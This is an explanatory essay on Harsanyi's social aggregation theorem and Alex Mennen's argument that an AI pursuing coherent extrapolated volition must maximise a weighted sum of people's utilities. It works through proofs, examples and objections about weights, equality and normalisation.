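# Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem Applied to Coherent Extrapolated Volition

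## What are coherent extrapolated volition and Harsanyi's theorem?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. A machine with this goal would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes would then agree. Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics about combining many people's preferences into a single ranking. Under its conditions, the combined ranking must come from adding up the individuals' utilities, each multiplied by a fixed number. CEV also needs a way to combine preferences, which raises the question of whether the theorem requires it to use this weighted sum.

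### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the idea as the aim of a "Friendly AI", a machine intelligence that can rewrite itself, grows far more capable than people, and still uses its power for good. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the paper.

Yudkowsky explains extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred wanted the diamond and picked A only on a wrong guess. To find Fred's volition, the helper extrapolates, imagining what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

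Fred's volition is easy to work out when he lacks only one fact. Now suppose that he is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and that someone wants to know his volition on what the code of a Friendly AI should be. To answer, Fred would need to spend years learning and work through moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. The present Fred might not recognise the person he would become. But his present wishes are still relevant. Although he may not know what a paperclip is, he would not want a machine that covers the solar system with them.

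CEV applies this procedure to everyone. The AI should act on what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had developed further in one another's company, but only where those wishes converge. The example of the boxes illustrates greater knowledge. An example of faster thinking is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would find and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought.

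The clause about the people we want to be deals with desires that we disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Because people change through contact with others, the extrapolation also has to model that contact, rather than a person who makes every decision alone.

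The word "coherent" limits the AI to acting where people's extrapolated volitions mostly agree. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to become paperclips, so the AI should protect them from that. It should leave pizza toppings alone, because extrapolated humans might never agree on the best one.

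An AI with one world to act on cannot leave everything alone, though. Arbital illustrates the difficulty with two people who ask for juice when the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a safe juice that both like. Failing that, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. The method of deciding matters much more when the choice affects several billion people and the whole future. Yudkowsky's paper makes agreement depend on how many people hold a wish and how strongly, but contains no formula.

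According to LessWrong's wiki, the extrapolation would then generate the AI's utility function, which ranks every outcome the AI could bring about by assigning each a number. This step would combine many people's wishes into a single ranking. In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Alex Mennen (2013) tried to make the step precise, and following his attempt requires some decision theory.

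### Lotteries and utility functions

"Utility" here has a precise sense from the theory of choice under risk. That theory studies choices between lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one outcome.

We can use lotteries to measure how much a person prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holiday destinations. Suppose Ann likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. This order alone does not show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters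 of the way up her scale, at 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

That number is also the expected utility of the lottery, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. We can rank lotteries that Ann has not yet considered in the same way. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375. A 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4, so she should slightly prefer it.

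All this assumes that Ann's preferences are coherent. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out what coherence requires in four axioms, known as the VNM axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, Ann either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, she also finds a given chance of B at least as good as the same chance of A, provided that the rest of the lottery is the same.

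A common defence of transitivity is that people who violate it will pay to get back what they started with. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will swap A for B, then B for C, and then hand over C and some money for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which suggests that continuity can hold even when one of the outcomes is death, although few people would say that they would stake their lives for ten dollars at any odds.

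A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Such a person is called VNM-rational. Ann can be VNM-rational without calculating anything. The numbers summarise her preferences among lotteries and don't measure how happy each city would make her.

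### Why utilities do not simply add

The values 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff were arbitrary. If we replace Ann's utility function u with 2u + 3, her three cities get 3, 4.5 and 5. The expected utilities of the two lotteries change from 0.375 and 0.4 to 3.75 and 3.8, so she still prefers the second. Her preference between any two lotteries stays the same, because the change doubles each expected utility and adds 3, which leaves the larger one larger. The same is true for any positive multiplier and any added constant. So u and 2u + 3 describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

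This freedom is harmless for one person, but not when someone adds two people's utilities together. Suppose Ann has to travel with Bob, whose utilities are 1 for Amsterdam, 0.4 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff.

| | Ann: u | Ann: 2u + 3 | Bob | Total using u | Total using 2u + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.15 | 4.9 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

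The total favours Bangkok on Ann's first scale and Cardiff on her second, although neither traveller's preferences have changed. The doubling causes the switch, because every difference between cities on Ann's scale now counts for twice as much against Bob's. Adding 3 has no effect on the ranking, since it raises all three totals equally.

Knowing more about people's preferences would not make their utilities comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that two people could agree about every possible lottery even if one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the least bad of several poor options. A sum of utilities therefore means nothing until each person's utility function has a fixed zero point and unit. A rule for fixing these is called a normalisation, and the VNM axioms do not supply one.

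### The theorem of 1955

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi considered a group of individuals who each rank the same lotteries, together with an aggregate ranking of those lotteries. One can read the aggregate as the preferences of society, or of a moral observer who judges on society's behalf. The theorem assumes that every individual and the aggregate are VNM-rational. It also assumes that if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregate (the shared-indifference axiom).

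Now write U₁, U₂, … Uₙ for utility functions that represent the preferences of the n individuals, and W for one that represents the aggregate's. Marcus Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives the conclusion in its modern form. There are numbers a₁, a₂, … aₙ and b such that, for every outcome,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the weights, and these assumptions alone do not guarantee that they are positive. The constant b adds the same amount to the value of every outcome, so it never affects a choice. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, calls the aggregate function "affine" in the individual functions, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Harsanyi's original wording, which the blog essay *Harsanyi vs The World* (2018) reproduces, has no constant. In that version, W is zero whenever every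 individual's utility is zero, and each person's weight is the value W takes when that person's utility is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

The shared-indifference axiom applies to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes, and this gives it consequences even though it covers only cases in which nobody minds. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this by comparing two lotteries. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first lottery, a coin toss determines whether Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, the toss determines which of the two gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut.

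Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so each is indifferent between the lotteries. The aggregate must then be indifferent too, even though only the first lottery treats the two alike. An aggregate that ranked outcomes by the utility of whoever fares worse would break the axiom. It would prefer the first lottery, since somebody is certain to get a coconut under the second. A weighted sum of their utilities has the same expected value under both lotteries, whatever the weights are.

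### What Harsanyi wanted it for

Harsanyi's theorem contributed to moral philosophy as much as to economics. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, count it among his main arguments for utilitarian ethics. Classical utilitarians hold that well-being consists in pleasure or happiness, that the good is the sum of everyone's well-being, and that right action maximises the good. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. This left open why the good should be a sum rather than, for instance, a function that gives extra weight to equality.

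Harsanyi derives the sum from the standard axioms for choice under risk and a condition that makes the aggregate depend only on individuals, with no room for what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". None of these premises involves addition. His Impartial Observer Theorem, which *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) names alongside this one, is a separate argument that starts from what a person would prefer given an equal chance of being anyone in society.

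### Mennen's post

Mennen wrote about the theorem in a post dated 5 January 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, decision theory and artificial intelligence. The post was aimed at readers who already knew about CEV and Friendly AI, especially those who disliked the idea of settling humanity's future by adding up utilities. Mennen argues that an AI acting for humanity has to put each person's utility function on some agreed scale and then maximise a weighted sum of them. The argument uses axioms slightly different from Harsanyi's to conclude that any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everyone.

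## How does Mennen get from three axioms to a weighted sum?

Mennen keeps Harsanyi's assumption that everyone is VNM-rational and replaces the shared-indifference axiom with two conditions about preference. The resulting axioms are:

1. Every person is VNM-rational, and so is the AI.
2. If every person prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B (the unanimity axiom).
3. There is at least one pair of options, A and B, such that every person prefers A to B.

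Mennen's theorem is that an AI satisfying all three maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of the people's utility functions.

### What the axioms assume

Mennen defends Axiom 1 on the grounds that people widely agree any rational agent must satisfy the VNM axioms. A commenter pointed out that humans don't satisfy them. One reply was that CEV would presumably extrapolate people first, which would give them rational preferences. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't guarantee this, since people with more knowledge and more time to think might still violate continuity or independence. Whether the AI itself has to be VNM-rational is a separate question, which becomes important when fairness calls for a lottery.

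Mennen's only argument for the unanimity axiom is that it would be a little ridiculous to claim that every member of a group prefers A to B but the group does not. The theorem fails unless the axiom covers lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes. A commenter who read it as covering only guaranteed outcomes proposed a counterexample with three people and four outcomes.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Proposed aggregate |
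|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only certain outcomes that all three people rank the same way are 4 and 1, and the aggregate ranks 4 higher too. Mennen answered with a lottery. An even chance of outcome 2 or outcome 3 is worth 0.5 to Alice, 0.5 to Bob and 1 to Charlie, so all three prefer it to outcome 1, while the aggregate is indifferent. The aggregate therefore violates the unanimity axiom. (It also happens to equal Alice's utility plus Bob's minus Charlie's, so it was a weighted sum all along, with a negative weight.)

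Axiom 3 ensures that the unanimity axiom applies to at least one case, and it fails when two people have exactly opposed preferences. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2025) uses an example from the economist John Weymark with three possible outcomes. One person cares only about getting the first, the other cares only about avoiding it, and the aggregate utility function assigns value only to the third. The two people never prefer the same thing, so the aggregate cannot violate the unanimity axiom, yet it is not a weighted sum of their utility functions.

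Mennen thinks such cases are very rare, because even terrorists care at least a little about something besides the opposite of what you care about. Mathematically, Axiom 3 holds whenever the utility functions and a constant function are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Mennen suggests including the constant function in a later comment. It is needed because two people with utility functions u and 1 − u agree about nothing, even though u and 1 − u are linearly independent on their own.

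### From unanimity to shared indifference

The proof first recovers Harsanyi's axiom from Mennen's. Suppose that everyone is indifferent between A and B. By Axiom 3, there are also options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. Take a small probability p and attach a chance of C to A, and the same chance of D to B:

- Lottery A′ yields C with probability p and A otherwise.
- Lottery B′ yields D with probability p and B otherwise.

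Everyone prefers A′, because they do not mind whether they get A or B and they would rather have the chance of C. By the unanimity axiom, the AI prefers A′ too. If W is the AI's utility function, this means that

pW(C) + (1 − p)W(A) > pW(D) + (1 − p)W(B),

which we can rearrange as

W(B) − W(A) < [p/(1 − p)] × [W(C) − W(D)].

This inequality holds for every p above zero. As p shrinks, the right-hand side approaches zero, so W(B) cannot be greater than W(A). If we instead attach the chance of C to B and the chance of D to A, the same reasoning shows that W(A) cannot be greater than W(B). The AI must therefore be indifferent between A and B.

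Mennen imagines a reader asking what harm there is in the AI having a preference of its own when nobody else minds. Suppose the AI values B at 0.01 more than A, and C at 1 more than D. With p at 0.001, the AI gains about 0.01 and loses 0.001 by choosing B′ over A′, so it picks the lottery that everyone likes less. Mennen concedes that a preference that only broke ties would be harmless. But a utility function cannot contain such a preference, because any fixed difference in utility outweighs a small enough chance of something else. One commenter restated the theorem as the claim that an AI that brings in values people do not share will give up some of what people value to satisfy those added values.

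### From shared indifference to a sum

Mennen refers readers to Harsanyi's paper and a 1992 paper by the economist Peter Hammond for the rest of the proof, but also gives a short linear algebra argument in the post's comments. The argument is easiest to follow with a finite number of outcomes. Each person's utilities for the outcomes form a row of numbers, as do the AI's, and an additional row of ones represents the constant function.

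Suppose that the AI's row is not a combination of the other rows. Then, by linear algebra, there is a list of numbers z, one for each outcome, that add up to zero. If we multiply these numbers by any person's utilities, outcome by outcome, the results also add up to zero, but if we multiply them by the AI's utilities, the results do not.

We start with a lottery that gives every outcome an equal chance and add a multiple of z to its probabilities, small enough that none becomes negative. The probabilities still total 1, so the result is also a lottery. Each person has the same expected utility from both lotteries, but the AI does not, which contradicts shared indifference. The AI's row must therefore be a combination of the people's rows and the constant, which is the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

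The earlier example, in which Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, illustrates this. Suppose an AI multiplies their utilities instead of adding them.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Product | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both get coconuts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Bob gets his fruit | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only Ann gets her fruit | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both get their fruit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each outcome starts with a probability of 1/4. Adding a quarter of z produces the earlier coin toss in which both people get their fruit or neither does, and subtracting a quarter of z produces the toss in which exactly one of them does. Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two tosses, as before, but the AI scores the first at 0.5 and the second at 0. By the argument with C and D, if we made the second toss slightly better for each of them, the AI would still choose the first, against both people's preferences.

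### The case for an equality term

Mennen argues that equality is good only because people are risk averse, and that their utility functions already account for this. On this view, the AI doesn't need to value equality separately from total utility, though many people would want it to. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility equal to the square root of the number of loaves they own. Each would rather have 50 loaves for certain than an even chance of 100 or none, since the square root of 50 is about 7.1 and the gamble's expected utility is only 5. If the AI has 100 loaves to hand out, an equal split gives a total utility of about 14.1, while giving everything to one person gives 10, so the sum alone favours the equal split.

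An equality term would therefore have to concern the distribution of utility itself. Consider an AI that maximises u₁ + u₂ minus the gap between them, and give it this choice:

| | Person 1 expects | Person 2 expects | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) for certain | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Both people prefer the toss, but the AI picks the certain option. It would do so even if that option gave each person only 0.1, for a score of 0.2. Making the equality term smaller does not remove the conflict. If the AI subtracts only a tenth of the gap, the toss scores 3.6 and a certain 1.9 for each person scores 3.8, so the AI again picks the option both people like less.

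Mennen asks whether equality matters enough to accept this, and calls the axioms "extremely rudimentary" and the intuition in favour of an equality term "untrustworthy". The post originally went further and told readers to follow the mathematics when it conflicts with their intuitions about decision theory. A commenter said this oversold the case, because a theorem's conclusion follows from its premises, and someone who dislikes the conclusion should be asked which premise they reject. Mennen agreed and removed the line.

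An egalitarian can reject unanimity over lotteries while keeping it for certain outcomes. This AI never breaks unanimity between certain outcomes, because its score is always twice the lower of the two utilities, and anything that makes both people better off raises the lower one. With the lottery, both people prefer the toss before the coin lands, but it is sure to leave one of them with nothing, and that person will then wish they had taken the 1.5. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality of well-being in itself has a principled reason to reject unanimity over such prospects. The egalitarian therefore knowingly accepts the failure in Mennen's example, though it is a real drawback, since both people know the odds and neither has made a mistake.

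### Is VNM utility well-being?

Mennen's claim about risk aversion also depends on what the utility numbers measure. Suppose the second 50 loaves would do Ann as much good as the first 50, but she dislikes gambles. Her utility function would still curve like a square root, and the sum would favour an equal split because of her caution rather than her needs. Someone who loves gambling could have a utility function that curves the other way, even if extra loaves did them very little good.

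According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, the economist Amartya Sen made the general objection to Harsanyi that VNM utilities help to predict choices between lotteries but have no independent meaning as measures of welfare, so the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". Weymark added that even the sum is partly a convention. If we squared each person's utility function, assuming that the utilities are positive, the new numbers would rank lotteries just as well, provided that we stopped calculating expected values from them directly. The same aggregate would then be a sum of their square roots.

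Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by imagining a classical utilitarian who measures well-being independently of risk and ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. Ranking these outcomes by one person's well-being must give the same order as that person's preferences, but the sizes of the differences may not match. Fleurbaey and Mongin crucially assume that the utilitarian can extend the ranking by total well-being to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and shared indifference.

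Harsanyi's theorem implies that the extended ranking is a weighted sum of VNM utilities. The ranking must also order certain outcomes by total well-being. So some function of total well-being equals a sum of separate functions of each person's well-being. If people's circumstances can vary enough, all these functions must be straight lines, so well-being and VNM utility differ only in their zero point and unit. Any other aggregate that meets Harsanyi's conditions is then a weighted sum of well-being, although the weights may be unequal.

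The result answers Sen only for those who grant the crucial assumption. Someone who thinks that Ann's caution distorts her utility function will say that a utilitarian should sometimes overrule shared indifference under risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that rejecting the VNM or unanimity conditions would avoid their conclusion. Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi did not confuse two separate quantities. On that view, the dispute is largely about what "well-being" means. Mennen can prove the theorem without settling this dispute, and warns readers that twice the utility may not match their idea of twice the goodness. But that warning makes it harder to claim that utility functions already contain everything that matters about equality.

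### Agreement that rests on different beliefs

In the examples so far, everyone agrees on the probabilities. People can also agree on a choice because they disagree about the facts. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary of the economist, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Suppose victory is worth 1 to each side, defeat 0 and a settlement 0.6. If each side thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, both prefer war. They cannot both be right, and if the chances are even, war is worth 0.5 to each, less than the settlement.

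Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity, and argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that agreement on a preference should not bind society when people have different reasons for it. When a commenter on Mennen's post raised the economic literature on the problem, Mennen answered that an AI could estimate probabilities more accurately than anyone, so the unanimity axiom could refer to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. In the war example, both sides would then prefer the settlement. This fits CEV well, since a helper who knows where the diamond is should not hand Fred the wrong box. But the theorem then no longer protects people from an AI overruling a choice they all actually make. Another commenter doubted that "accurate" probabilities exist outside special cases such as dice.

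The theorem does need a repair of this kind. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) recount in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's result fails when people hold different beliefs. According to Nascimento, Mongin later proved that if both tastes and beliefs are diverse enough, an aggregate that respects unanimity has to copy one person's tastes and one person's beliefs.

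Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler avoided this problem in 2004 by applying unanimity only where everyone assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. The aggregate's utility function is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of individual beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante object that people may assign the same probability to an event only because each lacks information that somebody else has, and that averaging their beliefs would lose that information.

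Their own theorem uses events on which people with very different beliefs must nearly agree. For example, people might disagree about an unknown number between 0 and 1, but under mild conditions they will all give a digit far along its decimal expansion about a one in ten chance of being 7. If unanimity is required only for choices that depend on such events, in the limit where agreement becomes exact, the aggregate's utility function must be a weighted sum, but its beliefs are unrestricted. This supports Mennen's reply, since an AI can then add up people's utilities while relying on its own estimates of the facts.

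### How much does a violation matter?

Another commenter asked why the mere possibility of violating unanimity should be decisive, and how likely and how harmful a violation would be. Mennen conceded that an AI might never face such a choice, but said that nobody could rely on this. Mennen thought it hard to deny that the AI would be improved by a rule telling it to choose whatever is best in expectation for everyone, whenever such an option exists, but with that rule it would no longer be VNM-rational.

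The AI with the equality term shows why, because the added rule makes its preferences circular. It prefers the coin toss to a certain (1.5, 1.5), because both people do. It prefers (1.5, 1.5) to a certain (3, 0.5), because the people disagree and it scores the two options 3 and 1. But it also prefers (3, 0.5) to the toss, because the people disagree again and it scores these options 1 and 0. Mennen also argued that a weighted sum has no comparably convincing failure. The commenter replied with the utility monster, which is a problem about weights.

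Nascimento bounds how far the AI's utility can be from a weighted sum when the AI violates unanimity by a limited amount. Suppose that whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, the AI's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Then some weighted sum plus a constant, with no negative weights, stays within ε/2 of the AI's utility for every lottery. The converse is also true. When the number of outcomes is finite, and in many other cases, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the worst violation. The bound is uninformative once ε reaches the full range of the AI's utility, because a constant alone would then be within ε/2.

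If each person's utility can be anything from 0 to 4, the AI with the full equality term has scores from 0 to 8. Its worst violation is 4, since it scores a certain (2, 2) at 4 and the coin toss at 0, although both people are indifferent between them. The nearest weighted sum is u₁ + u₂ − 2, which never differs from the AI's score by more than 2. If the AI subtracts only a tenth of the gap, the worst violation falls to 0.4 and the distance to the nearest weighted sum falls to 0.2. A designer can therefore keep the violations small, but only by building an AI that comes very close to maximising a weighted sum.

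The commenter cannot tell from this how often violations would occur, and ε measures their size on the AI's scale rather than by how much people lose. Nascimento also considers an AI that must follow a unanimous preference only when each person would gain at least a threshold amount. The bound then depends on the sum of these thresholds, each multiplied by that person's weight, so calculating it requires knowing the weights.

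## What does the theorem say about the weights?

The theorem guarantees that some set of weights describes the AI's preferences, but it does not determine which set. An AI can satisfy the axioms whether it treats everybody alike or serves one person and ignores the rest. The axioms also restrict the signs of the weights, more tightly than Mennen thought.

### Existence without choice

A weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utility function it multiplies. If an AI maximises the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities and we double Ann's utility function, her weight becomes 1/2 and Bob's stays at 1, but the AI's choices don't change. Similarly, if an AI gives Ann a weight of 1,000 and Bob a weight of 1, we can multiply Ann's utility function by 1,000 and report both weights as 1. Equal weights therefore indicate fairness only if the utility functions have been normalised fairly.

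A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* suspected that many people able to build or fund such an AI want more than a one-seven-billionth share of the future. Mennen answered that they could insist on a normalisation "blatantly biased" in their own favour. The theorem would still hold, since there is no objective way to define an unbiased normalisation.

A dictatorship also satisfies the axioms. In the earlier example of Alice, Bob and Charlie, the proposed aggregate values only outcome 4 and violates unanimity. The commenter who proposed it then added Diana, who values only outcome 4. The same aggregate now satisfies every axiom, because it is Diana's utility function and no preference is unanimous unless she shares it. Her weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Mennen agreed and said that being a weighted sum is "not a strong enough requirement to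 rule out all bad aggregations".

Mongin takes up a related objection from Sen. The theorem gives weights for one fixed set of utility functions, and those weights need not match the weights for any other set. An AI could give Bob a weight of 1 if he prefers Amsterdam and 0 if he prefers Cardiff, and satisfy the axioms in both cases. Classical utilitarians want equal weights whatever people prefer.

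d’Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by considering many utility functions for each person at once and adding an anonymity condition, under which the aggregate is indifferent when people swap utility levels. If Ann is at 3 and Bob at 1, for example, the aggregate must not mind if Ann moves to 1 and Bob to 3. But this treats a 3 on Ann's scale as equivalent to a 3 on Bob's, so we need a normalisation before the condition makes sense.

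### Can a weight be negative?

Harsanyi's shared-indifference axiom allows negative weights. For example, an aggregate utility function that gives value only to outcome 4 equals Alice's utility plus Bob's minus Charlie's. When all three are indifferent between two lotteries, this aggregate has the same expected value for both, so it satisfies the axiom. The unanimity axiom is stricter.

| Lottery | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Alice + Bob − Charlie |
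|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of outcome 4, otherwise outcome 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Even chance of outcome 2 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the second lottery. The aggregate prefers the first, because it counts Charlie's large gain as a loss.

Asked by a commenter about the signs of the weights, Mennen thought that the three axioms were probably not quite enough to exclude negative ones, and suggested also assuming that the utility functions are linearly independent. We can then find two lotteries, A and B, such that everyone prefers A but Charlie gains far more from it than anyone else does. If Charlie's weight were negative, the AI would prefer B, which violates unanimity. The same argument works for each person, so no weight is negative.

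In fact, Mennen's axioms are enough without the extra assumption. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, proved that unanimity, together with at least one case of unanimous preference, guarantees a set of weights in which none is negative and at least one is positive. They used the separating hyperplane theorem, by which a flat boundary can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.)

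One version of the proof starts with the expected utility each person gains from having lottery A instead of lottery B, for any pair of lotteries. With two people, the gains g₁ and g₂ are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and with n people the gains give a point in n dimensions.

Now take the pairs between which the AI is indifferent. Their points, together with all multiples of those points, form a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane. By the unanimity axiom, this set never enters the region where everyone gains, because the AI would then prefer A. Both sets are convex, so a flat boundary separates them. The boundary consists of the points where

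a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ = 0

for some numbers a₁ to aₙ that are not all zero. We can choose their signs so that the sum is never negative in the region where everyone gains. None of the numbers can then be negative. If a₁ were, a huge gain for the first person and tiny gains for the others would make the sum negative.

The flat set extends in both directions from the origin, so it can stay on one side of the boundary only by lying within the boundary. The sum is therefore zero whenever the AI is indifferent. By Axiom 3, there is a pair of lotteries for which everyone gains, so the sum and the AI's gain are both positive for this pair. Multiplying a₁ to aₙ by the right positive number makes the two equal. The gains for any other pair are a multiple of the gains for this one plus a point in the flat set, so the sum equals the AI's gain for every pair, and the rescaled numbers a₁ to aₙ are the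 weights.

Without Axiom 3, a weight may have to be negative. De Meyer and Mongin give an example in which one person wants exactly the opposite of what the aggregate wants and a second person is indifferent to everything. The two people never share a preference, so the aggregate never contradicts a unanimous one, but it can only be a weighted sum if the first person's weight is negative.

Whether the weights are unique is a separate question, and it depends on linear independence. Once Diana joins the group, the aggregate that values only outcome 4 is her utility function, but it also still equals Alice's plus Bob's minus Charlie's, so the weights 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, −1, 0 describe the same AI. A negative weight therefore does not show that the AI violates unanimity if another set of weights describes the same AI and has no negative weights. Pivato gives a condition that makes the weights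 unique up to a common multiplier. For each person, there must be two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

Economists have worked out which signs follow from which version of unanimity.

| Condition on the aggregate | Weights that must exist |
|---|---|
| Indifferent whenever everyone is | Some set, with any signs |
| Finds A at least as good as B whenever everyone does | A set with no negative weights |
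| Prefers A whenever everyone does (with Axiom 3) | A set with no negative weights and at least one positive |
| Prefers A whenever someone does and nobody prefers B (with Axiom 3) | A set with only positive weights |

Mennen's axioms are in the third row, so they allow Diana to be a dictator. The fourth condition would rule this out, because Alice prefers outcome 3 to outcome 1 and nobody, including Diana, has the opposite preference. But it would still allow an AI to give Alice a billionth of Diana's weight.

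### Utility monsters and the choice of scale

Many people who dislike adding up utilities worry about utility monsters. Suppose each of a hundred people gets one unit of utility from a loaf of bread, but a monster gets a thousand units. Maximizing the plain sum would mean giving every loaf to the monster.

Mennen first dismissed the problem because Wikipedia described a utility monster as someone who gets increasing utility from each additional resource. After learning the usual meaning, Mennen replied that the AI can multiply the monster's utility function by a small number. With a weight of 1/1,000, a loaf counts the same whoever receives it. This is a good answer for VNM utility, because preferences over lotteries cannot show that the monster's gains are really a thousand times larger. Someone who thinks they are needs other evidence, and must still decide whether larger gains justify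 a larger share.

Whatever weight the monster gets, the AI has to apply the same exchange rate to small and large sacrifices. If it would take one unit from other people to give the monster a thousand, it must also take a million units to give the monster a billion.

Mennen also suggested normalising utility functions so that they all stay within certain bounds. If everyone's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, a monster can never gain more than 1. The AI would then refuse to help the monster if each of the hundred others had to lose more than 1/100. The disadvantage is that someone who barely cares what happens gets the same range as someone for whom the choice is a matter of life and death.

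### The egoist and the altruist

Even when two utility functions are on a common scale, adding them may be unfair if people care about one another. Mennen gives the example of an egoist and an altruist. Let e stand for how well things go for the egoist personally, and a for how well they go for the altruist. The egoist's utility function is e, and the altruist's is the average of the two, (e + a)/2. Their sum is

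e + (e + a)/2 = 1.5e + 0.5a,

so the egoist's own interests count three times as much as the altruist's. If the AI has one loaf to give away, worth one unit to whoever eats it, the egoist gets it.

Mennen proposed giving the altruist's utility function extra weight, and perhaps using it alone. Only the second option makes the two people's interests count equally. If the altruist's function has weight w, the total is (1 + w/2)e + (w/2)a, so e has the larger multiplier for any w.

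Another commenter imagined a spiteful "maltruist", who subtracts the egoist's interests instead of adding them. If m is how well things go for the maltruist, the maltruist's utility function is (m − e)/2, and adding the egoist's gives 0.5e + 0.5m. A plain sum therefore gives the maltruist's interests the same weight as the egoist's, but gives the altruist's interests a third of the egoist's weight.

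One could reply that the altruist has lost nothing, because they want the egoist to do well and the AI has acted on that wish. This is reasonable if the AI's job is to satisfy preferences of every kind. But people could then get more for themselves by caring less about others. The commenter who brought up the maltruist thought that Harsanyi's theorem has little to do with such arguments, although they are what people care about when they resist a weighted sum.

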